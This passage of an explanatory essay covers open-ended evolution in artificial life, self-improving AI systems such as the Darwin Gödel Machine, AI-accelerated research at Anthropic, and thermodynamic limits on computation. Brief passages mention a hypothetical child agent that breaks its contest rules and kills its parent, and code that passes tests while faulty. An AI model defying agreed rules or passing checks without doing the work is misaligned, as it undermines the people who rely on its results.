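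A type can also last by luck. To allow for this, researchers run a neutral shadow, a copy of the simulation with the same mutation rate and the same timing of births and deaths, but with the individuals that reproduce or die chosen at random. They then look for the activity level above which a type is more likely to come from the real run than from the shadow. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that this method gave a threshold of 50 in the Ecolab model, whereas other studies had arbitrarily used 10.

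*A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) applied the statistics to Evita, a system much like Tierra but without parasites. Its self-replicating programs made most of their gains in copying speed at the very beginning. After that, the population drifted among genomes that copied themselves equally well. In the fossil record, by contrast, diversity and total activity rose faster than linearly over more than 500 million years.

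Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, added Echo, a model whose agents fight, trade and mate, and distinguished three classes:

| Adaptive activity | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | bounded | zero | zero | neutral shadows, Echo at extreme mutation rates |
| Bounded | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo at moderate mutation rates with frequent interaction |
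| Unbounded | unbounded | positive | bounded | fossil record |

The contrast with the fossil record is striking but not conclusive. Recent fossils are more plentiful than old ones, which exaggerates the rise in diversity. The fossil data have no neutral shadow, so the researchers assumed that any family of species that left fossils was well adapted. They also noted that the fossil curve resembles the early part of a curve from one of their simulations, so life on Earth may not have reached its plateau yet. A growing number of families also doesn't show that organisms are becoming more capable.

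The statistics can also rank a system too highly. A single type that never changes keeps adding to its counter, so mean activity can rise forever without any innovation. Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues (2018), in *The MODES Toolbox*, warn that it is fairly easy to build a system that reaches the top class without being open-ended in any interesting sense. They propose four separate measures instead:

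| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Change | lasting genomes that were absent from the previous sample |
| Novelty | lasting genomes that have never appeared before in the run |
| Complexity | the largest number of informative instructions in any lasting genome |
| Ecology | the diversity of lasting genomes |

A genome is lasting if it still has descendants after a set number of generations. An instruction is informative if replacing it with a blank one affects fitness.

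Dolson and colleagues tested the measures in Avida. Without tasks to perform, programs quickly became more complex, then simpler again as their copying code became more efficient, after which their complexity levelled off. With rewards for the nine logic functions, complexity was still rising at the end of the runs. But new genomes gradually became rarer, presumably because useful mutations were harder to find.

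López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, object that some of these measures make sense only in Avida. That seems too strong, since Dolson and colleagues also applied all four to a much simpler model. López-Díaz and colleagues instead propose a single number, Ω, for systems that settle into repeating cycles of states. It is zero if the system stays in one cycle forever, and grows with the number of cycles the system visits, their length and how long it stays in them. Ω can therefore show that new behaviour keeps appearing, but not that the behaviour is useful.

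### Why do artificial populations stagnate?

One possible reason improvement stops is that the list of rewarded tasks is finite. A program that performs all nine logic functions in Avida gets no reward for performing a tenth. But most populations stopped well short of that limit. Fewer than half of those in the EQU experiment evolved EQU, and the populations that Kumawat and colleagues offered 127 new tasks typically acquired about 30 to 42 of them.

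The evidence that improvement stops is clearest when genome length is fixed. Dolson and colleagues evolved strings of 20 bits in which each bit's effect on fitness depended on its neighbours. Complexity soon reached 20, the highest possible value, and stayed there. With 100 bits, it reached 100. The 32-byte programs of Cicala and colleagues have a similar limit.

Removing the ceiling isn't enough to keep programs improving. When Tierra stopped favouring short programs, they grew longer without becoming more complex. In the population that Moreno and colleagues followed, genomes grew from 100 instructions to about 1,500, but the number of instructions that measurably affected fitness peaked at 48 before the run was half over, then declined. Part of that decline may be an artefact, because the longer programs ran more slowly and the tests became less sensitive.

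A third possible cause is an unchanging environment. When Dolson and colleagues switched the fitness rules for their bit strings every 500 generations, each switch caused a burst of change that soon died down. Switching between fixed conditions doesn't keep creating new tasks. Bedau and colleagues suspect that the missing ingredient is organisms that create new niches for one another. Some evidence for this comes from Chromaria, a world of coloured circles that can reproduce only after finding a place that matches their colours. They then settle there and alter the colours that later circles encounter. Dolson and colleagues report that L. B. Soros removed three conditions in separate experiments: the need to find a matching place, the creation of new places by new types, and the circles' control over where they went. Soros found strong evidence that sustained change and novelty needed all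 three.

Population size seems to matter less, at least within the range tested. In Avida, increasing the population from 500 to 2,000 programs made little difference when there were no tasks and slightly increased change when there were. Cicala and colleagues gave one task to a population 32 times as large, but the extra size did not make up for the missing easier tasks. Very small populations do worse because chance can override selection. But even the largest of these populations is tiny compared with life on Earth, so the experiments can't rule out an effect at a much larger scale.

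A final possible reason improvement stops is that programs can't extend their instruction set. A general-purpose instruction set can express every possible computation, but the choice of instructions still affects which programs mutation is likely to find, as the failure of self-replicators to appear in SUBLEQ suggests. *The Stacked Autoencoder Evolution Hypothesis* (2026) discusses the view that open-ended evolution depends on enlarging the space of possibilities as well as on variation and selection. An early system called Physis allowed programs to modify their own low-level language. However, according to *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025), nobody yet has a method for generating new languages like this for open-ended simulations, so this explanation remains largely untested.

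These causes may also work together. In the computer model of *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2025), complexity kept growing only beyond a critical threshold. Chance had to keep creating new possibilities without overwhelming the other forces, and there had to be enough resources to find and adopt changes that added complexity. *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) describes how programs rewritten by language models can stagnate too.

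### Arms races and cycles

Competing programs can create new tasks for one another, because each improvement on one side poses a problem for the other. In Avida, parasites drove hosts to evolve EQU in this way. Moreno and colleagues found signs of a similar arms race between two strains. In four cases, a strain had a change that was harmful when the strain was alone but beneficial when the other strain was present. In another case, a change helped a strain alongside the other strain's earlier version but hurt it alongside the current one, so the other strain may have evolved a countermeasure. The software helped sustain the arms race by penalizing any strain that exceeded half the population, which kept both alive.

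An arms race can also cycle through the same types. Suppose hosts carry one of three marks, A, B or C, and each parasite recognizes only one mark. While parasites that recognize A are common, hosts with B spread. Parasites that recognize B then become common, and hosts with C spread. By then few parasites recognize A, so hosts with A can spread again. Every new host is fitter than the one it replaces, but after three replacements the population is back where it began.

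The novelty measure can detect such cycles, because a returning genome counts as change but not as novelty. In Dolson and colleagues' Avida runs, change and novelty were almost identical, so there was little cycling. But these runs had no parasites to drive an arms race. In the population studied by Moreno and colleagues, a form that grew in two stages apparently reverted to an older, simpler form three times and later reappeared.

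Cycling is less likely if opponents can still overcome old defences, as the parasites in Avida often could. Even then, only nine functions were available in the arms race.

### Bacteria that keep getting fitter

The best-known laboratory test of whether evolution levels off is the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE), in which twelve populations of *E. coli* bacteria have evolved separately for more than 60,000 generations in a constant environment. The researchers first used a model in which improvement gradually stops, but Nautilus' *Can Life Ever Be Perfectly Adapted to Its Environment* reports that the bacteria had already passed the model's predicted limit.

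According to the LTEE website, a power law, which has no upper limit, fits the rise in fitness significantly better than a curve that levels off. A power law fitted only to the first 20,000 generations accurately predicts fitness up to generation 50,000. Two invented curves show why early data alone can't establish whether fitness has a ceiling. The power law is (1 + *t*/200)<sup>0.1</sup> and the curve with a ceiling is 1 + 0.7*t*/(*t* + 4,000), where *t* is the number of generations and the ancestor's fitness is 1.

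| Generations | Power law | Curve with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.27 | 1.23 |
| 20,000 | 1.59 | 1.58 |
| 50,000 | 1.74 | 1.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.34 | 1.70 |

The curves are almost equal at 20,000 generations and clearly differ only later. The power law keeps rising, but more and more slowly. In this example, fitness would take about two trillion generations to reach ten times its original value. The good fit shows that the bacteria were not close to a limit after 50,000 generations, but it can't show that fitness could rise forever, since a bacterium can't divide instantly.

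Capability could stop increasing even if fitness never does, because a population can keep getting fitter through ever smaller improvements at the same task. Dolson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that fitness in Avida rises indefinitely, yet the complexity of their programs levelled off in an environment without tasks. One of these twelve *E. coli* populations evolved the ability to grow on citrate, but its fitness had been rising long before that.

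Fitness also depends on the competition. Moreno and colleagues made 100 comparisons between representatives of their population and the population of the previous stage, and found a clear gain in fitness in 57 of them. But an early form grew faster in empty space than any later one. Beating recent competitors therefore doesn't show that the latest organisms would do better than their distant ancestors at every task.

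### Unlimited complexity and undecidability

*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* asks what endless growth in complexity would require if one excludes trivial cases such as the counting quine. Its main theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The system is deterministic and computable, and it can pass through infinitely many states without repeating itself.
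- An organism is adapted if a short program can work out a description of the environment from the organism's state. This happens infinitely often, though not necessarily all the time.
- Complexity keeps reaching new heights and never falls back too far in between. The paper calls this strong open-ended evolution.
- The measure of complexity gives random strings a low value.

One such measure is sophistication, which splits a near-shortest description of an object into a rule and patternless data, and counts only the length of the rule. A random string has low sophistication because its rule is little more than "print the following data".

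According to the theorem, if all this holds, no program can calculate when adapted states occur. The proof is by contradiction. If a program could calculate the time of the *i*th adapted state, that program and the simulator would together form a fixed rule that turns *i* into that state. Infinitely many values of *i* have no pattern and count as leftover data, so the sophistication of the corresponding states could hardly exceed the length of the fixed rule. Complexity would then keep falling back, which contradicts the third assumption. Any algorithm for recognizing adapted states in such a system can therefore handle only a limited number of them.

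Undecidability is therefore necessary for this kind of growth, but the theorem doesn't show it is sufficient. The paper's only example of strong open-ended evolution is a version of Chaitin's model, which no computer can run because it requires a solution to the halting problem. The paper conjectures that the result holds for every suitable measure of complexity, but notes that Bennett's method for generating logically deep strings may be a counterexample.

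The theorem is also about complexity, not capability. A population could keep getting better at its tasks without meeting the strong definition, because a better program can be simpler than the one it replaces.

Real computers don't meet the first assumption because their memory is finite, so a deterministic simulation must eventually repeat itself. But this limit isn't what stops improvement in the experiments. Tierra's memory alone, which holds about 60,000 five-bit instructions, has roughly 10<sup>90,000</sup> possible states, and its populations stagnated after visiting a tiny fraction of them.

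## What changes when programs design their own changes?

Tierra and Avida mutate programs at random, without regard to whether a change will help. In the EQU experiment, most populations never evolved the function, even after testing millions of genomes. A program that could predict which changes are likely to help might need far fewer attempts.

One advantage of blind mutation, though, is that nobody has to judge the result, because a program that copies itself badly leaves fewer copies. A program that redesigns itself to do something other than copying needs a test of whether the new version is better.

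### Can a parent judge its child?

Mahoney asked in 2008 whether a program could improve itself without help. He was interested in recursive self-improvement in which only the parent decides whether a child is fit to continue. *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes a message in which Mahoney adds that the agents must know their goal and be able to test themselves and their offspring for progress towards it. By this standard, evolution doesn't qualify, because animals want to eat and survive, not to maximize competitive fitness, but books on how to write books might.

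A parent program may not recognize a child more intelligent than itself. Human judges have the same limitation. Mahoney considered tests such as winning an election or producing a hit film, which are judged by large crowds that he took to be more intelligent than any individual. But no larger crowd exists that could test for intelligence beyond that of all humanity.

He then turned to tasks that are hard to do but easy to check. For example, finding two primes whose product is 10,403 takes some searching, but checking the answer 101 × 103 takes one multiplication. A parent can therefore check a result that it could not have found itself.

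In one version, an agent makes a randomly altered copy of itself, the two play chess, and the loser dies. Mahoney pointed out that the child might not accept the rules and might kill its parent after losing its queen. Even if both follow the rules, improvement stops once they play perfectly. But that limit is far off, since AlphaZero became superhuman without coming close to solving chess completely.

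Factoring larger and larger numbers has no such ceiling, but Mahoney objected that nobody has proved factoring to be hard. It seems hard only because many people have looked for a fast method and failed, so an agent that finds one has only shown that it is slightly more intelligent than they are. Even a proof wouldn't guarantee that a particular number is hard to factor, because a type of problem can be hard in general and still have many easy cases. For example, finding numbers in a list that add up to zero is thought to be hard, but the answer is obvious if the list contains both 1 and −1. Mahoney concluded that choosing hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them.

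This objection matters if the aim is to prove how intelligent an agent is, but a parent only needs to compare its child with itself. If the child takes an hour to factor random numbers that take the parent a day on the same computer, the child is more capable at factoring, however hard the problem is for anyone else. This doesn't show whether the child is better at anything else.

In Mahoney's last proposal, the agents make up the problems themselves and again compete to the death. He expected this to fail because a randomly altered child is usually worse than its parent, and the contest is too unreliable to compensate. For illustration, suppose one change in ten is an improvement, each of the other nine does as much harm as the improvement does good, and a contest picks the better agent 80% of the time. In 100 contests between parent and child, eight better children win and so do 18 worse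 ones, so the lineage declines. With these odds of improvement, it would improve only if contests picked the better agent more than 90% of the time.

Longer matches can identify the better agent more reliably. If the better agent wins 60% of single games, it wins about 98% of 101-game matches. Reliable testing therefore takes many games but is still possible, provided the games measure the right ability. It would also help if more of the proposed changes were improvements. If half were, most accepted changes would be improvements as long as the contest picked the better agent more than half the time.

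### Changes that come with a proof

Mathematical proofs are also hard to find and easy to check. Schmidhuber (2003) used this in *Gödel Machines* to design a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help.

A Gödel machine starts with one program that acts in its environment and another that searches for proofs. The search begins from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the goal and the machine's own code. Including its own code causes no infinite regress, for the same reason that a quine can print itself. The goal is typically to maximize the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life:

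*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)],

where *r*(*t*) is the reward at the present step, *T* is the last step and E stands for the expected value. The machine then works as follows:

1. The searcher writes a candidate program that would change the machine's code.
2. It looks for a proof that running the candidate at a stated moment gives a higher *u* than leaving the code as it is.
3. If it finds a proof before that moment has passed, the machine runs the candidate, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.
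4. Otherwise, the search continues.

The searcher only has to prove which value of *u* is larger, not calculate either one. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worth the moment the change takes, whatever the rewards turn out to be.

If the machine leaves its code as it is, it continues searching and might find a better rewrite later. So a proof that switching now gives a higher *u* also proves that waiting for something better isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, though this guarantee depends on the machine's axioms being correct. Blind evolution offers no such guarantee, because selection can favour a small gain that rules out a larger one.

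It also depends on finding the proofs. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove, so the machine has to skip some real improvements. Schmidhuber replies that humans can't do much about unprovable improvements either, but people use trial and error to adopt many improvements that nobody has proved.

Search time is a more practical obstacle. The searcher runs many short proof-writing programs and gives longer ones a smaller share of the time. If there are 32 possible instructions, a 20-instruction program gets about one part in 32<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>30</sup>. Finding the proof can therefore take on the order of 10<sup>30</sup> times as long as running the right program alone. Schmidhuber proves that this factor doesn't grow as the tasks get harder, which makes the search optimal in one mathematical sense, but it would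 still take too long on any real computer. The machine may later install a faster searcher, but the original one has to find the first proof.

Proofs that a self-change will help are easiest to find in simple worlds. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the best strategy is to press a lever repeatedly, and a short proof shows that the machine should stop its lengthy preparations and start pressing. For an ordinary program, nobody has axioms that predict the effect of a typical change.

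### Tests in place of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs with tests. Their system evolves coding agents, each of which consists of a language model and the Python code that gives the model its instructions and tools. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round of the algorithm produces one new agent:

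1. The software chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few working children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent edits its own code to add the feature, which produces a child.
4. The software tests the child on ten tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
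5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. Otherwise, the software discards it.

A run had only 80 rounds, compared with millions of genomes in Avida. The language model can propose sensible changes because it learned from a lot of human writing and code. Mahoney's rule against outside information would exclude that knowledge. Each attempt is also expensive, and a single run on one set of tasks took about two weeks.

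The researchers used two standard sets of programming tasks. SWE-bench asks for changes to existing Python projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, after evolving on SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used during evolution | 14.0 | 38.0 |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2 | 30.7 |
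| Polyglot, after evolving on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| SWE-bench, after evolving on Polyglot | 20.0 | 24.5 |

On Polyglot, the gain was 24 percentage points on the tasks used during evolution but only 16.5 on the full set. Part of the difference is probably luck, since the agent that scores best on 50 tasks is likely to be one that happened to suit them. The last two rows are the strictest tests because evolution never used those tasks. Both show a gain, though the last is small.

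The language model stayed the same throughout, so all the improvement came from the code around it. Later agents could view selected lines of a file and replace specific text, while the first agent always handled whole files. They also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best one. Multiple attempts can raise the score by using more computation, so the gain in capability may be smaller than the gain in score.

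The new code was useful with other models too. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, the first agent scored 19.0% and the best agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5%. With o3-mini, the two agents scored 23.0% and 33.0%.

Two control runs each left out one part of the algorithm. In one, the first agent made all the changes to its successors, so the agent doing the editing never improved. Scores rose early but soon levelled off. The other had no archive, so every change built on the latest working version, and one bad change made later progress harder. The full algorithm outscored both controls on both sets of tasks. The ancestry of its best SWE-bench agent includes two dips in performance, much like the harmful mutations on the way to EQU.

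### Does the program get better at improving itself?

A coding agent that is better at programming isn't necessarily better at improving coding agents. Zhang and colleagues assume that it is, because modifying a coding agent is itself a coding task. The control with a fixed editor supports this assumption but isn't conclusive, because the two runs soon contain different agents and the editors are no longer modifying the same ones.

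*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a more direct check, the swap test. Researchers give an early and a late version of the improver the same starting program and the same budget, then compare the results. If the early version raises the program's score from 20% to 30% and the late version raises it to 40%, the late version is the better improver, at least for that program. If the late version had started with a program that scored 50%, its final score would not show that it was the better improver.

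Of the 90 studies in the audit that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, 60% tested the final program on tasks not used to select it, but only 22% tested the results of two or more repeats of the whole process. Across the audit, 26 studies claimed a better improver, but only four compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with matched budgets. Most of these claims therefore lack the evidence needed to distinguish a better improver from a better starting point.

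Several successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine try to improve the improver. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by the performance of all its descendants. It would rank an agent that scores 35% and has children that score 50% above one that scores 40% and has children that score 30%. This addresses a problem that also arose in Avida, where the fittest self-replicator could have little capacity to evolve.

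*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the method beyond coding. An agent that gets better at another kind of task doesn't automatically get better at editing code, so the procedure for making changes has to improve separately. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that performs tasks and another that designs changes, and it can edit both. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

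*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that the bound on information still applies when a system edits its improver, the part that designs its changes, if the system's resources are fixed and computable. A single program can then simulate every change.

### Why the outside test remains

All these systems still need something to tell them which changes to keep. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them study systems that improve against a fixed outside standard. The survey ranks the possible judges by reliability:

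| What judges a change | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | a program that checks proofs | covers few kinds of task |
| Running the result | software tests | faulty code can pass |
| Learned judge | a model that scores answers | limited by the judge's own competence |
| The model's own signals | its confidence in an answer | can reward confident mistakes |

Self-improvement has worked best with judges near the top of the table. The survey describes this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law, but one experiment it reports tested an outside check directly. Models from three providers criticized and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback, and the amount that changed from round to round fell by 55%. A single verification step in the third round made the changes larger again.

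Instructions that people wrote for particular skills raised agents' task success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while instructions written by language models brought no measurable gain. One later system closed this gap by testing and revising the instructions.

These results partly support Mahoney's doubts, since programs that rely only on their own evaluations tend to stop improving. But an external evaluator doesn't need to be more intelligent than the program. For example, a simple proof checker can verify proofs it could never find.

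Training can fail even with a reliable test. One study trained language models to write code and rewarded them based on whether it worked. Their success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, because of the training process itself. Nobody has established how much outside feedback would prevent such failures.

A system may also keep getting better at a tested task that is no longer worth doing, and its score will not show this. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the tests evolve with the agents, so the tests can become harder as the agents improve. This might keep improvement going for longer, but when the tests change too, a rising score alone doesn't show that the agents are more capable.

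### AI that helps build the next AI

AI companies now use their models to help develop the next ones. The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an outside evaluator that examined the maker of the Claude models. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimates Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and is 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Progress also depends on computing power, so to double its overall pace, AI must speed up the researchers' own work by much more, perhaps tenfold, as Cotra (2026) roughly estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating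 AI research right now*. The 80% figure is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI's share falls below half after accounting for the growth in computing power for experiments.

Claude models help people write code and run experiments, and Anthropic then trains a new model. This is a form of recursive self-improvement with people still involved, but it differs from self-copying under selection. Researchers keep a change because it improves the results they care about, whereas programs in Tierra copy themselves with errors, and a mutation spreads only if it leads to more surviving copies. Anthropic also decides how many copies of a model to run, and someone has to supply the chips and electricity to train each new one.

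## How much energy and matter do copying and computing need?

Training an AI model takes chips and electricity, and so does running Tierra. Whatever resource requirements an experimenter sets inside a simulation, the computer running it must use a minimum amount of energy whenever it erases information. Physics also limits how much information a given amount of matter can hold and how fast that matter can compute.

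### Why erasing a bit releases heat

Stored knowledge needs a physical medium because two different pieces of knowledge can be told apart later only if they are stored as different physical states. Lloyd argues in *Computational capacity of the universe* that every physical system registers information just by existing. An object with *N* distinguishable states can hold log<sub>2</sub>(*N*) bits. Tierra's 80-instruction ancestor takes up 400 bits, so each copy needs at least 400 parts with two possible states each.

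In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out what it costs to erase a bit. Imagine a box that contains a single gas molecule. If the molecule is in the left half, the bit is 0, and if it is in the right half, the bit is 1. To reset the bit to 0 without knowing its value, one can push a piston in from the right until only the left half of the box remains. The pressure of a one-molecule gas is *kT*/*V*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the absolute temperature and *V* the volume. Halving the volume at constant temperature therefore takes the work

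*W* = ∫ (*kT*/*V*) d*V* = *kT* ln 2.

The molecule has as much energy afterwards as before, so all this work leaves the box as heat. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, the amount is

1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit.

This is the Landauer limit. *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2011) gives a more general argument for it that doesn't depend on the gas. The laws of motion for an isolated system never turn two different states into one. If a computer turns both 0 and 1 into 0, the difference between them must remain somewhere else, usually in the random motion of molecules in the surroundings.

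Copying into blank memory has no such minimum energy requirement, because no two states merge. Overwriting old data does have one, unless the computer can use another copy of that data. It can then clear one copy by subtracting the other from it, and can undo this by adding the other back.

In a full Tierra memory, each new program replaces an old one. If the old program's 400 bits are all unknown, erasing them releases at least 1.1 × 10<sup>−18</sup> joules of heat. But if the old program differs from a surviving relative in only one instruction, the relative preserves the rest, and only about 11 bits are lost, enough to specify which instruction differed and what it was. The minimum energy depends on how much information is lost, so it is lower in a population of near-identical programs.

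### Computing without erasing

Ordinary computing erases information all the time. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Three of the four possible inputs give 0, so you can't tell from an output of 0 which input produced it.

A Toffoli gate avoids this by having three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips if both are 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two. Applying the gate again restores the original bits, so no information is lost.

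Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can consist entirely of reversible steps like this one. The intermediate results would soon fill the memory, and erasing them would dissipate the energy that reversible steps save. The computer can instead copy the answer into blank memory and then run the computation backwards, which leaves only the input and the answer.

The Landauer limit therefore applies to erasures, and a reversible operation can in principle use less energy. In the machines Bennett describes that are exposed to thermal noise, the energy lost per step approaches zero as they run more slowly, so saving energy takes more time. Errors add to the energy needed. Lloyd points out in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that correcting an error means getting rid of at least one unwanted bit.

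Experiments have gone below Landauer's limit for the simplest operation, moving a bit of data. Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov (2025), in *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit*, sent magnetic pulses around a ring of 256 superconducting elements at 4.2 kelvin. Each move released less energy than the limit of *kT* ln 2, with pulses circling the ring up to about 1.4 billion times per second. A second ring, which included components designed for reversible logic, released about 16 times the limit.

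These figures don't include refrigeration. The Landauer limit is about 71 times lower at 4.2 kelvin than at room temperature, but pumping the heat out into a room-temperature environment would use all the energy saved, even with an ideal refrigerator. Cooling alone therefore can't reduce the total energy needed for erasure.

Ordinary chips use a transistor technology called CMOS, which charges a tiny part of the circuit to represent a 1 and loses the charge's energy as heat when the 1 becomes a 0. According to *RENESIS* (2026), this takes about a million times the Landauer limit. A circuit can recover the charge only if it reverses the computation that put it there, so in practice irreversible logic uses far more energy than this limit. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) counts about a dozen research programmes that have built CMOS test chips with some form of charge recovery.

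In *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, Loss (2026) notes that such chips still move thousands of *kT* of energy for each element of a logic circuit, and proposes using the spins of single electrons instead. With the losses assumed for an existing device, the calculated energy per gate is about 100 times the Landauer limit at 4 kelvin, and a better device could go below the limit. Nobody has yet built a computer of this kind.

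### Does faster copying require more heat?

Living replicators also release heat when they copy themselves. In *Statistical physics of self-replication*, England (2013) tried to derive a minimum for this heat from how fast a replicator grows and how long it lasts. The argument starts from a general link between heat and irreversibility. A process that is much more likely to run forwards than backwards must increase total entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements are possible.

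Suppose each replicator makes copies at a rate *g* and turns back into its ingredients at a rate *δ*. In a short time d*t*, the probability of a new copy is *g* d*t* and the probability that this copy reverts is *δ* d*t*. England's bound is

*q*/*kT* + Δ*s* ≥ ln(*g*/*δ*),

where *q* is the heat released per copy and Δ*s* is the change in entropy within the system, measured in units of *k*. If copying is 1,000 times as fast as reversion and Δ*s* is zero, each copy must release at least 6.9 *kT*. Doubling the copying rate adds only another 0.69 *kT*.

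On this reading, a fragile replicator can grow faster than a durable one while releasing the same amount of heat. England applied the idea to an RNA molecule that doubles every hour and whose bonds last about four years. He calculated that the reaction must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and it releases about 10. DNA is far more durable, so the same reaction could not double it every hour, because that would require releasing at least 16 kilocalories per mole.

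England estimated that a dividing *E. coli* bacterium releases less than six times the minimum heat. The result is sensitive to how one models the cell's disintegration. His 2012 preprint had put the ratio at less than three.

Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general link between entropy and irreversibility but rejects its use as a limit on growth. The problem is the meaning of *δ*. It stands for a replicator turning back into exactly the ingredients it came from, at a fixed rate per replicator. Let *γ* be the rate at which a replicator forms from those ingredients without any other replicator to copy, and let *σ* be the entropy produced by making one. Applying the general rule first to copying and then to spontaneous decay gives

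*σ* ≥ ln(*g*/*δ*) and *σ* ≤ ln(*γ*/*δ*), so *g* ≤ *γ*.

Copying would then be no faster than spontaneous formation, which contradicts the idea of a self-replicator. The exact reverse of copying needs a second replicator to be present, just as copying does. In a simple chemical model, the rate of this reverse process therefore grows with the square of the population, whereas England assumed a fixed rate per replicator.

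Real replicators usually decay by processes other than the reverse of copying. RNA breaks down by reacting with water, and bacteria die without turning back into sugar and oxygen. England used the rates of such processes to estimate *δ*, assuming that true reversal is even slower. That assumption can be wrong for RNA. When one by-product of copying is plentiful, true reversal can take as little as a minute per unit of the chain, compared with about four years for breakdown by water.

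The assumption may well hold for *E. coli*, but the bound is then extremely weak. About one bacterium in 2,000 dies per generation. Putting this death rate into the formula gives a minimum of 7.6 *kT* per division, less than a cell gets from one molecule of its fuel, ATP. The actual figure is about 3.3 × 10<sup>11</sup> *kT*, over 40 billion times as much.

It is still true that a copying process must produce more entropy the less likely it is to run exactly backwards, but we can't use observed death rates to turn this into a general speed limit. *Thermodynamics of Darwinian selection in molecular replicators* (2021) derives a different bound for molecules that compete in a steadily diluted solution, and the exact reverse of copying is central to it. England also noted that a bacterium's chemical reactions probably limit its growth much more than thermodynamics does.

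### How close do cells come to the Landauer limit?

Cells build proteins and DNA by joining molecular units in a prescribed order. Because the units start out mixed at random, adding them to a chain differs from writing into blank memory. Choosing one of 20 amino acids fixes log<sub>2</sub>(20), or about 4.3 bits. The corresponding minimum energy at 300 kelvin is 1.24 × 10<sup>−20</sup> joules.

*The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues, 2017) compares the energy cells use with the thermodynamic minimum. Adding one amino acid to a protein takes four molecules of ATP, or 3.17 × 10<sup>−19</sup> joules, which is about 26 times the minimum. Copying one letter of DNA, which fixes two bits, takes about 165 times the minimum.

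| Process | Energy relative to the Landauer minimum |
|---|---|
| Moving a bit around the superconducting ring | less than 1 |
| Adding an amino acid to a protein | about 26 |
| Copying a letter of DNA | about 165 |
| Signalling at a synapse, the junction between nerve cells | 100,000 to 100 million |
| Switching part of an ordinary chip | about 1 million |

The ratios for cells depend on how one counts the possible arrangements of the ingredients. Treating every DNA unit in the mixture as distinguishable raises the minimum tenfold, so cells would be at only about 16 times the minimum. The calculation also leaves out the energy needed for some steps, such as gathering molecules spread through the cell.

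Whole cells can be less energy-efficient than their protein-building machinery. The smallest bacteria use so much energy replacing damaged proteins that they need over ten times as much energy per useful amino acid as the largest bacteria. Kempes and colleagues point out that the high efficiency of protein building doesn't prove that selection favoured low energy use, because other chemical reactions that do the same job might be equally efficient.

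### What could a kilogram of matter compute?

Even a computer that never erased anything would face limits on speed and memory. Here are three well-known ones, with values for one kilogram of matter. In the formulas, *m* is mass, *E* is energy, *R* is the radius of a sphere around the system, *c* is the speed of light, *h* is Planck's constant and *ħ* is *h*/2π.

| Limit | What it bounds | Formula | Value for one kilogram |
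|---|---|---|---|
| Bremermann | bits processed per second in an isolated system | *mc*<sup>2</sup>/*h* | 1.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> per second |
| Bekenstein | bits stored in a region of given size and energy | 2π*RE*/(*ħc* ln 2) | 1.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> in a one-litre sphere |
| Lloyd | elementary operations per second for a given energy | 4*E*/*h* | 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> per second |

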